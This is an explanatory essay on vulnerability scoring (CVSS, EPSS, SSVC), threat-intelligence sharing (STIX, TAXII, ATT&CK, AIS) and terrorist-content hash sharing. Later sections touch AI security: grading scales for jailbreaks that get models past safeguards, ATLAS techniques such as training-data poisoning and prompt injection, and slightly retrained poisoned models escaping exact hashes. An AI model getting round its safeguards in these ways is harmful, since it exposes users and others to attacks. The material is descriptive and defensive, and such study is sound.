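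A team with a deadline would like a lower CVSS score, and so would a vendor that doesn't want its customers to panic. A researcher hoping for a bounty would like a higher one. Reasonable people already disagree about how to read some of the metrics, so each of these parties can get closer to the score they want by choosing the reading that suits them, without entering anything false.

There is little evidence that people choose CVSS inputs to reach a grade they have already decided on. The clearest admission comes from a participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey, who had to score a minor weakness that can't do any damage by itself. The participant wrote that the calculation was "forced to have Low score by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector". They apparently did this because the honest answers gave an unreasonable result, not because they had anything to gain.

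The evidence on bounty hunters is statistical and only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreeing with the NVD about damage to availability were about five times as high for bug-bounty platforms as for other numbering bodies. They suggest, as one plausible explanation, that researchers may stress certain kinds of damage to qualify for rewards. Their data include only four such platforms.

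The same study compared the scores of 26,931 flaws on which the NVD and a numbering body had disagreed. Zhang and colleagues report that vendors who disagreed with the NVD tended to score flaws about 1.2 points higher, whereas companies playing down their flaws would be expected to score them lower. However, the 1.2 is a regression coefficient that compares vendors with other kinds of numbering body. Adding the model's constant of about −1.5 puts a typical vendor roughly 0.3 points below the NVD. On either reading, vendors as a group do not understate severity by much, though the average could hide a few that do.

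Most of the reasons scorers gave the researchers for differing scores were innocent. A company that ships Linux with extra protections switched on may be right to rate a flaw lower than the original developers did. In other cases the vendor knew something that the NVD's analysts didn't, or the description was too short to score from. Two analysts built a working attack on CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that lets a program break out of its container, and found that the attack required administrator rights inside the container. All four published assessments had rated the required privileges lower, with the NVD, Red Hat and Canonical saying none and SUSE saying low.

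Because honest scorers disagree this much, a vendor that deliberately lowered its scores by a point would be hard to distinguish from one that had read the guide differently.

Agreement between numbering bodies and the NVD may be improving. The share of bodies that typically differed from the NVD fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025, and descriptions became longer. This share comes from a looser count than the one behind the 194 of 266 figure, and it treats a flaw as agreed when the NVD gave no score. Some of the improvement may therefore only reflect the NVD scoring fewer flaws.

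### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023 and changed several of the metrics that people had found hardest to score. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* lists the main changes. Scorers no longer rate scope, and instead rate the damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. A new metric, attack requirements, covers part of what attack complexity used to cover. User interaction now has three values: none, passive (ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a page) and active (a deliberate step, such as importing a file). The stored scripting attack that split Wunder and colleagues' participants is therefore now easy to classify.

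FIRST also replaced the formula. Its experts compared and ranked groups of similar flaws, called MacroVectors, and gave each group a score. Software looks up a flaw's group in a table, then adjusts the score for differences within the group. The flaw in the worked example gets 9.3 under this method. Requiring either kind of user interaction still lowers its rating from critical to high, as it did under the old formula.

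CVSS survived partly because FIRST kept the 0-to-10 scale and the five grades, on which deadlines and contracts depend. Even so, users have been slow to move to version 4.0. Radical Notion noted in June 2026 that version 3.1 was still common across vulnerability databases. Among Wunder and colleagues' participants, 38% still used version 3.0 for daily work and 13% used version 2, often because a customer had requested it. One complained that clients want CVSS even for things it doesn't suit, because they have heard of it. It isn't yet clear whether people score more consistently with version 4.0. After its release, FIRST's working group spent several more meetings on what counts as user interaction.

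### Severity and risk

The base score measures how bad an attack could be and how easy it looks. Even if everyone gave a flaw the same score, that score would leave out whether anyone is attacking, how many machines have the flaw and what those machines do. A 6.5 flaw that criminals are using against a company's payroll system is probably more urgent than a 9.8 flaw on a test server that holds nothing of value.

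FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, however, 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessment and 59% used it to prioritise flaws, while only 55% used the optional scores that adapt it to their own situation. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, points out that filling in the optional metrics takes time and money that organisations might prefer to spend elsewhere.

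Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the best-known version of this criticism in 2018, adding that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically. NIST (2022) later tested the version 3 equation against the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close match. That answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about which flaws do the most harm.

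Spring and colleagues also objected in 2021 that CVSS ignores consequences for human life, such as when a flaw is in a medical device. The chatbot that approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin is an extreme case. Nobody stole data, tampered with anything or took the service down, so all three damage metrics are "none" and the base score is 0.0. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric for danger to people, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that supplemental metrics do not change the score.

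### EPSS and SSVC

Two newer systems deal with what the base score leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses data about the flaw and past attacks, and updates the estimate daily. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a study that followed EPSS for 360 days, during which an average of 677 flaws changed score each day. People don't fill in a form to produce the score, so they can't disagree about entries such as user interaction. But users can't easily check the model's reasoning, and the score doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do.

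People can still manipulate the inputs. In December 2024, researchers at the security company Morphisec showed that they could slightly raise an old flaw's EPSS score with fake social media posts and an empty code repository.

Spring and colleagues proposed the other alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. In CISA's version, an analyst assesses whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. The outcome ranges from "track", which means fixing the flaw in the normal cycle, to "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible. A hospital and a hobby website can therefore correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw, which would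 be inconvenient for a regulator who wants one number for everybody.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own exploitability index on 600 flaws that Microsoft fixed between April and July 2024. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.00 between CVSS and EPSS and barely higher for the other pairs. CVSS, SSVC and Microsoft's index put too many flaws in their top categories to help much with prioritizing them, while EPSS flagged very few.

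Near-zero agreement is unsurprising because the systems measure different things, and SSVC should give different answers to different organisations. It is more of a problem when a contract requires a company to "fix serious flaws first" without naming a system, because the company could pick whichever one gave it the least work. Some proposals combine several systems into a single score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describes one, CVPS, that uses CVSS, EPSS, evidence of actual attacks and the importance of the affected business system, but nobody has yet validated it on a large scale.

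### Severity scales for AI

People who design severity scales for AI have borrowed heavily from CVSS. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scale for AI agents called AIVSS. The latest version is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS builds on a CVSS 4.0 score and adds "amplification factors" for the traits that make an agent more dangerous than ordinary software, such as acting without approval or using outside tools.

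AIVSS therefore inherits any disagreement about the underlying CVSS answers and adds new judgements, such as how autonomous the agent is. OWASP also describes the result as a risk score that can inform decisions to limit an agent's features or stop using it, which is close to the use of CVSS that FIRST warns against. AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* notes that the scale was still in community review and the weights were still being validated. Good weights wouldn't guarantee that two people scoring the same agent got the same number, and checking whether they do would take a study like Wunder and colleagues'.

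Anthropic has proposed a common framework for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with a narrow range of cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed the framework on 30 June 2026, when it announced the model's return. Anthropic set out an early draft in a later post.

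The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and its upper four grades have the same names as those of CVSS: low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
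- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional grade, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Jailbreaks in each grade should be several times worse than those in the grade below.

Unlike a CVSS base score, the grade depends on when someone assigns it. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour by the same model rates CJS-0. The grade reflects risk more closely than the base score does, because it measures what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. But a jailbreak's grade also falls whenever a rival releases a comparable model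 with weaker safeguards. If every company's models became more dangerous at the same pace, each new jailbreak could still get a low grade.

The rule against lowering a grade prevents understatement only at the last step. The scorer still chooses the four numbers that go into the total, and a developer grading its own model has an obvious reason to choose low ones. The discoverability score is zero if a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret and reaches its maximum if the technique is public. This gives a researcher who thinks a company isn't taking a report seriously an incentive to publish the technique, which could raise the report's grade. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports and assess their severity itself, which would at least take the grading away from the developer.

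Anthropic's post includes worked examples but no test of whether different people would give the same jailbreak the same grade. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposed its own rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as "CVSS-style" and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those three criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four, so companies may be settling on the categories before anyone has checked how consistently people apply them.

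One AI scale has been tested for consistency. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent did when attacked, on a scale that starts at L0 (harmless behaviour) and includes L4 (actions such as sending data outside the organisation) and L6 (an escalating chain of actions). Three AI models from different developers graded records of agents' behaviour, and each matched the reference grades exactly more than 85% of the time. Agreement among the three was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, far higher than among the human scorers on the contested CVSS metrics.

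But all three models graded every L6 case as L4, because they identified the worst single action and missed the step that made it worse. The overall agreement figure barely reflects this error, since the models agreed with one another. A company that used them to decide which cases needed an urgent response would have missed every L6 case in the test.

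## Shared threat intelligence: STIX, TAXII and ATT&amp;CK

While CVE and CVSS describe weaknesses in software, threat intelligence describes the people who attack it and the traces they leave. Companies share this information so that what one victim learns can protect others. If a bank finds malware that sends its employees' passwords to a certain server, a second bank can block that server before the same attackers target its own employees. The second bank's firewall can do this within minutes only if it can read the first bank's warning.

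Security teams often use STIX, TAXII and ATT&CK together. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a schema for threat warnings, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a way to transmit them. OASIS, an industry standards consortium, maintains both. ATT&CK is MITRE's taxonomy of attackers' methods.

### A warning in STIX

STIX describes an attack as a set of objects. One object might represent a piece of malware, another the group that uses it, and another the software flaw it exploits, identified by its CVE number. Other objects, called relationships, each link two of these, for example to record that the group "uses" the malware.

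Firewalls and scanners mainly need the indicator, an object that contains a pattern to look for. The first bank's warning might look like this (the details are invented):

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--5b0f6f0e-3c1d-4f0a-9a43-6d1e0c7b2a91",
  "created": "2026-03-02T09:15:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-02T09:15:00.000Z",
  "name": "Server that receives stolen passwords",
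  "confidence": 80,
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-04-01T09:00:00Z"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| type, spec_version | The object is an indicator, written in STIX 2.1 |
| id | A unique identifier, which the bank's software generates at random |
| created, modified | When the bank wrote the record and when it last changed it; a correction keeps the id and gets a later "modified" date |
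| name | A label for human readers |
| confidence | How sure the bank is, from 0 to 100 |
| pattern, pattern_type | What to look for (here, one internet address) and the language of the pattern |
| valid_from, valid_until | The period in which a match is a sign of trouble |

The indicator doesn't identify the malware, so the bank would add a malware object and a relationship that cites both ids and records that the indicator "indicates" the malware. If another company later works out who is behind the attack, it can link its own objects to the bank's without rewriting anything.

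The name, the confidence and the end date are optional, so a record can follow the schema without them. If the end date is missing, other companies may keep blocking the address long after the attackers have left and the hosting company has rented it to someone else.

### Delivering the warning and naming the method

A TAXII server holds STIX objects in collections, and its operator decides who can read each collection and who can add to it. The second bank's software uses an encrypted web connection to request anything added since it last checked, then passes new indicators to the firewall without anyone having to read an email or retype an address.

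ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Phishing is technique T1566, under the tactic "initial access", and T1566.001 is phishing with an attachment. A STIX record can include these IDs.

Attackers can rent a new server in minutes, but learning a new method takes longer, so a warning about a technique stays useful after the addresses have changed. Such a warning is harder to act on, because a firewall can block an address automatically, but a person has to work out what a technique such as phishing would look like in a particular company's logs.

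### The US government's sharing programme

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service, created by CISA in 2016, that passes indicators between companies and government agencies in real time. Contributors send STIX records. CISA removes the contributors' names, and software checks the records for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, has reviewed the programme repeatedly, and the figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column includes defensive measures, such as rules for detecting an attack.

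| | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The early reviews found that participation had grown but questioned the quality of the information shared. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA improve quality by getting participants to share more, finishing system upgrades and hiring staff for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) reported that participation rose again in 2019 and 2020 but that progress on quality was limited.

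The volume then collapsed because one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing in 2022. This cut the federal collection by 99%. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS.

The recovery in 2024 also came from one contributor, a security platform that joined that March and passes on its customers' indicators. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million indicators in each. The annual total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of the platform's indicators twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

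The loss of participants has several explanations. The Record reported that the inspector general found CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that produce data. CISA officials also said that some federal agencies preferred to share only within government, and that some were reluctant to put resources into preparing their findings for outsiders. Recipients complained less about the number of indicators than about the difficulty of picking out those relevant to their sector. Some of their security devices can store only a limited number, so they preferred smaller sets chosen for their industry. CISA has since added a score for its own opinion of each indicator, and recipients can filter by that score.

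Evidence that AIS stopped attacks is thin. For its 2025 report, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those it interviewed called the service useful and effective, but participants who find a service useful are more likely to respond. The report gives no count of attacks blocked because of a shared indicator.

### Legal protection for companies that share

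A company that shares details of an attack may worry about lawsuits, and competitors who exchange information can face antitrust claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) adds that the Act exempts the shared material from freedom-of-information requests and guards against the loss of legal privilege over it.

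Congress let the law expire on 30 September 2025. It revived the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). On 3 February President Trump signed another extension, which ran to the end of September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries asked for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

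A long renewal of the law has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and which Paul has criticised for trying to influence content moderation.

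The lapse was a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation for companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Existing members already had contracts and working relationships, so they were probably the least likely to stop sharing.

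Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI. He thinks its definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share, but he would like them to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs. Whether the law covers these threats matters to AI companies that already share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the feeds contain

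A shared format makes indicators readable, but they can still be wrong, late or irrelevant. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight of malicious files, mostly from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds included public blocklists, paid services and contributions to ThreatExchange, a Facebook platform where hundreds of organisations shared data. No standard taxonomy of address feeds existed, so the researchers sorted them into six categories, including scanning (probing computers for weaknesses), password guessing and spam.

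Most addresses appeared in only one feed in their category. The share was 73% for scanning, 88% for password guessing and over 97% for the other categories. The researchers found the same pattern in data from 2016.

Nobody has a full list of the internet's attackers, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were clearly mistaken. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that had not been reachable in the week before it appeared. Some spam feeds may include such addresses on purpose. The 21 feeds that listed addresses used by popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, are harder to defend. A company that automatically blocked everything in those feeds would have cut its staff off from sites they needed.

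To estimate how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that records attempts to contact them. In the first three months of 2018, it detected 20.7 million addresses that were scanning the internet. All the scanning feeds combined contained less than 2% of these addresses. They contained about 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

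These were mostly free or inexpensive feeds. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading commercial vendors, in a market segment where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to share the data, so one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators.

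Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet their indicators for those groups hardly overlapped. On average they shared 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file fingerprints. The highest overlap in addresses for any one group was 21%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second vendor listed it on average more than a month after the first, although that average is based on only 44 indicators.

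Differences in format don't explain these results. The commercial vendors used proprietary formats, and some of Li and colleagues' sources were plain lists, but both teams converted the data before comparing it. Bouwman and colleagues counted an indicator as valid for 360 days, which would tend to overstate the overlap.

Another obstacle was that vendors name attacker groups differently, so the same group might be Deep Panda in one report, APT19 in another and KungFu Kittens in a third. Bouwman and colleagues used a mapping of these names maintained by security researcher Florian Roth, but could match only about 30% of the indicators to a group on it. STIX has a field for a group's aliases, but someone still has to decide whether two names refer to the same group, and vendors who see different parts of its operations may disagree.

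Much of the data people share in STIX doesn't use links between objects. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) collected about 6 million pieces of STIX data from public sources and found that more than 90% were malware signatures and web addresses.

Low overlap is partly a reason to share, since companies that see different attackers have more to learn from one another. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 customers, and one at an oil and gas company often heard about threats from others in the sector before the paid vendors reported them. But the telescope results suggest that even a pooled feed can miss most of what it is supposed to cover.

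The interviews also help explain why vendors face little pressure to improve. Customers rarely measured how many threats a feed missed. They preferred small, curated feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time, and price had little influence on their choice. AIS is free to its users, but CISA spends about $1 million a month to run it. With 105 direct participants in 2024, the cost is about $114,000 per participant per year, roughly the price of one of the cheaper subscriptions from a leading vendor. Some agencies also receive the data indirectly, so the cost per recipient would be lower.

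### The break between STIX 1 and STIX 2

MITRE developed the first version of STIX for the Department of Homeland Security. It used XML, a text format for nested data, and often allowed several ways to record the same fact. Two tools could therefore both comply with the specification and still be unable to interpret each other's files. OASIS took over in 2015 and published STIX 2.0 in 2017, which used JSON, the simpler format in the bank's example, and stored relationships as separate objects.

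Software written for STIX 1 cannot read STIX 2, and TAXII changed just as much. Converters exist, but some STIX 1 content has no equivalent in STIX 2. For example, STIX 1 had a detailed incident object, which version 2.0 dropped. Version 2.1 restored it as a stub with little more than a name and a description, so anyone who wants to record who was harmed and how has to write an extension.

CISA switched AIS to STIX 2.1 and TAXII 2.1 in March 2022 and kept the old service running until May 2023. Half of the participants had already left in 2021, so the switch cannot explain most of the decline, though it may have made recovery harder. In the DHS OIG report, published eight years after STIX 2.0, officials said that vendors still supported the latest specifications inconsistently. This made it hard for agencies to load shared indicators into their security tools. CVE kept its old numbers valid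 when it introduced longer ones, and CVSS kept its scale when it replaced its formula, but STIX 2 gave existing software no similar continuity.

ATT&CK had a milder version of the problem in 2020, when MITRE divided many techniques into sub-techniques. MITRE published a mapping from the old numbers to the new ones, but where one old technique had become several, a person still had to decide which one each detection rule belonged to.

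Many organisations also use MISP, a free sharing platform whose format rivals STIX. It began in the Belgian military in 2011, and CIRCL, the Luxembourg centre behind the GCVE numbering system, now leads its development. A MISP "event" groups related pieces of evidence, and a flag on each piece marks whether it is suitable for automatic detection. A team that installs MISP can exchange events with other MISP users straight away, whereas STIX began as a specification that vendors had to build into their products.

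MISP can import and export STIX, so neither group of users has had to switch formats, but the people who maintain the mappings have to update them whenever either format changes. Details with no equivalent in the other format may end up in custom fields that the recipient's software ignores.

### How vendors advertised their ATT&CK results

ATT&CK became a marketing tool after MITRE started testing security products against it in 2019. In each round of the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates the techniques of real attacker groups, step by step, on a test network protected by the vendor's product, and then publishes what the product detected. MITRE gives no overall score, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025) notes that MITRE does not judge which outcomes are better.

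Vendors calculated their own scores from MITRE's published results. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) describes how SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109 in 2022. The next year, Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage, which they could do by counting steps that a product had logged without raising an alert. A customer would have had to read the definitions to see that these figures measured different things.

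MITRE announces the attackers in advance and also lets vendors change their products' settings during the evaluation, which Techzine compares to an open-book test. In 2024 MITRE added more harmless activity to see whether products could tell it apart from an attack, and began recording how many alerts each one raised. Some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts for all kinds of noise. Such settings help a product catch every step of a simulated attack, but a real security team would be too busy with false alarms to notice the true ones. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% was probably using unrealistic settings, showing only the results that suited it, or treating the exercise as a competition.

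Customers need to know whether a product recognises separate steps as one attack, which even honest detection figures don't show. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) reanalysed MITRE's results to examine this ability and to find the step at which each product intervened.

Participation fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to put their resources into their products. Palo Alto Networks also said in its announcement that it had achieved "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds.

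Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave a fuller account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He acknowledged that taking part was expensive, that MITRE might have made the test too hard, and that a forum where vendors helped set its objectives had lapsed. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike competes with all three companies that left and was still taking part. Vendors with a perfect score to advertise may also have seen little benefit and some risk in a harder test.

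Most of the weaker performers were no longer taking part by 2025. According to Techzine, about two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attackers' steps in 2024, whereas the average detection rate in 2025 was close to 100%. CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported full detection coverage, but Forrester found that CrowdStrike's product raised a handful of alerts in each scenario while Sophos's raised hundreds, though the console might hide some of them. Sophos was also one of three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms.

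MITRE planned to revive the vendor forum for 2026. That September, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined a rival programme run by SE Labs. Competition might produce a better test, but testers who depend on vendors' participation also have a reason to avoid publishing results that embarrass them.

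### Threat intelligence for AI systems

MITRE's ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It uses the same structure of tactics and numbered techniques, and adds techniques such as poisoning training data (AML.T0020) and prompt injection (AML.T0051). Its case studies include the attack on Proofpoint's email filter that received a CVE number. Like ATT&CK, it classifies the actions of attackers, so a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice when nobody has tampered with it doesn't fit naturally.

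In October 2024 MITRE added a scheme for sharing AI incidents, with partners that included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident, and trusted contributors receive anonymised records of others' incidents. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) also hides its contributors' names, but it handles much simpler material, such as internet addresses, which rarely reveal much about the victim. The record of an AI incident may need to describe the product and quote a user's conversation. Removing enough detail to protect the company could leave too little for others to act on. Outsiders can't see the shared records, so they can't judge how often this happens.

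*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) surveys what defenders of AI systems could use as indicators. Some of these already fit in the STIX indicator format. For example, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found malicious model files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and published the files' fingerprints and a related internet address.

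Other signs of an attack are harder to write as a pattern. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in data sets and altered training scripts. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single byte changes, so an attacker who slightly retrains a poisoned model would escape an exact match. The researchers therefore recommend "fuzzy" fingerprints, which stay similar when files are similar. Malware analysts already use them, but the researchers leave designing and testing versions for AI to future work. Companies would also have to agree on how similar two models must be to count as a match, which they don't have to do for internet addresses.

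The survey describes ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature sources. Other sources are sparse. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from after 2023.

Collections of prompt-injection attacks are larger but vary in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues report that HiddenLayer, an AI security company, assessed 11 data sets that developers might use to build or test a filter. HiddenLayer recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected five. The rejected sets include HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 samples but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text. Another rejected set is labelled inconsistently, so a filter trained on it could learn to block ordinary requests.

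## Fingerprints of illegal and terrorist content shared between platforms

Social media companies already use fuzzy fingerprints, like those Krawczyk and colleagues suggest for AI models, to recognise illegal pictures and videos. A company that finds an illegal picture can share its fingerprint so that other companies can look for copies on their own services without exchanging the picture itself.

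### How software fingerprints a picture

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file. People who share illegal images often add a watermark or change the file format, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). An ordinary cryptographic hash would therefore miss many copies. A perceptual hash is a fuzzy fingerprint based on what the picture looks like.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit through which technology companies share hashes, mainly uses PDQ, an algorithm that Facebook released in 2019. GIFCT (2021) describes how it works. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a small standard size, which removes most of the detail that light edits affect. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which breaks the picture down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps a 16-by-16 grid of the results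 and records each as 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise, which gives a 256-bit hash.

Software compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The PDQ hashes of unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of their 256 bits. A common rule for PDQ treats a distance of 31 or less as a match. A higher limit would catch copies with heavier edits, but it would also flag more harmless pictures by mistake.

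False matches can be very rare. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) cites large private tests of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, in which the false positive rate was about one in 50 billion. Those tests assumed that nobody was trying to fool the system.

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains how content found on one platform can be detected on another. Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a propaganda film. The site hashes it and adds the hash, with a label, to GIFCT's database. When someone uploads a copy to a second platform, that platform's software hashes the upload, finds the match and sends the film to a reviewer, who applies the platform's own rules. Adding a hash doesn't automatically remove anything from another member's service.

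### Child abuse images and terrorist content

Hash matching suits child sexual abuse material particularly well. Most countries ban the material regardless of why it is shared, and they define it in fairly similar ways. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) adds that offenders often share the same images repeatedly, and that bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keep databases of them. According to *All-time hash data* from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, people view and grade every image on its hash list, and a separate team checks their work.

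Terrorist content is harder to handle because terrorism has no universally agreed definition, as GIFCT's *FAQs* acknowledge. The purpose of a post also matters. A recruiter and a war crimes investigator might upload the same video, and both copies would have the same hash.

### GIFCT's borrowed definition

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. They limited the shared database to images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list because they needed a rule all of them could accept. Members sorted this material into four categories: imminent threats, graphic violence against defenceless people, glorification of terrorist acts, and recruitment and instruction.

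Using the UN list let the companies avoid an argument over definitions, but it also meant that nearly all the hashed content came from groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the shooting. He belonged to no listed group, so GIFCT created a separate label for his video. The database could not hold PDFs, so members could not share hashes of his manifesto. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later that year cited the manifesto as an inspiration.

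In July 2021 about 93% of the database's 320,000 distinct items still came from groups on the UN list. That year the consultancy BSR assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights. Many of the people it consulted thought the database's narrow scope reflected a disproportionate focus on Islamist rather than white supremacist content. GIFCT now says widening its categories will help address an "Islamist extremist-bias", which it attributes to counterterrorism in general.

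GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) expanded the hash-sharing database to cover attackers' manifestos, extremist groups' branded publications and certain web addresses. Material from a producer outside the UN list can now qualify if it calls for violence and the producer is not a government body, has a recognisable mark such as a logo or slogan, and promotes hatred of a protected group. These rules no longer depend on a government's list, but they exclude a national army's videos regardless of content and may miss extremists who have no recognisable mark.

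At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and about 200 texts. Members had added 119,764 hashes for one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, compared with 90,772 for the Christchurch attack and three for a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. The number of hashes does not reliably show how serious an attack was.

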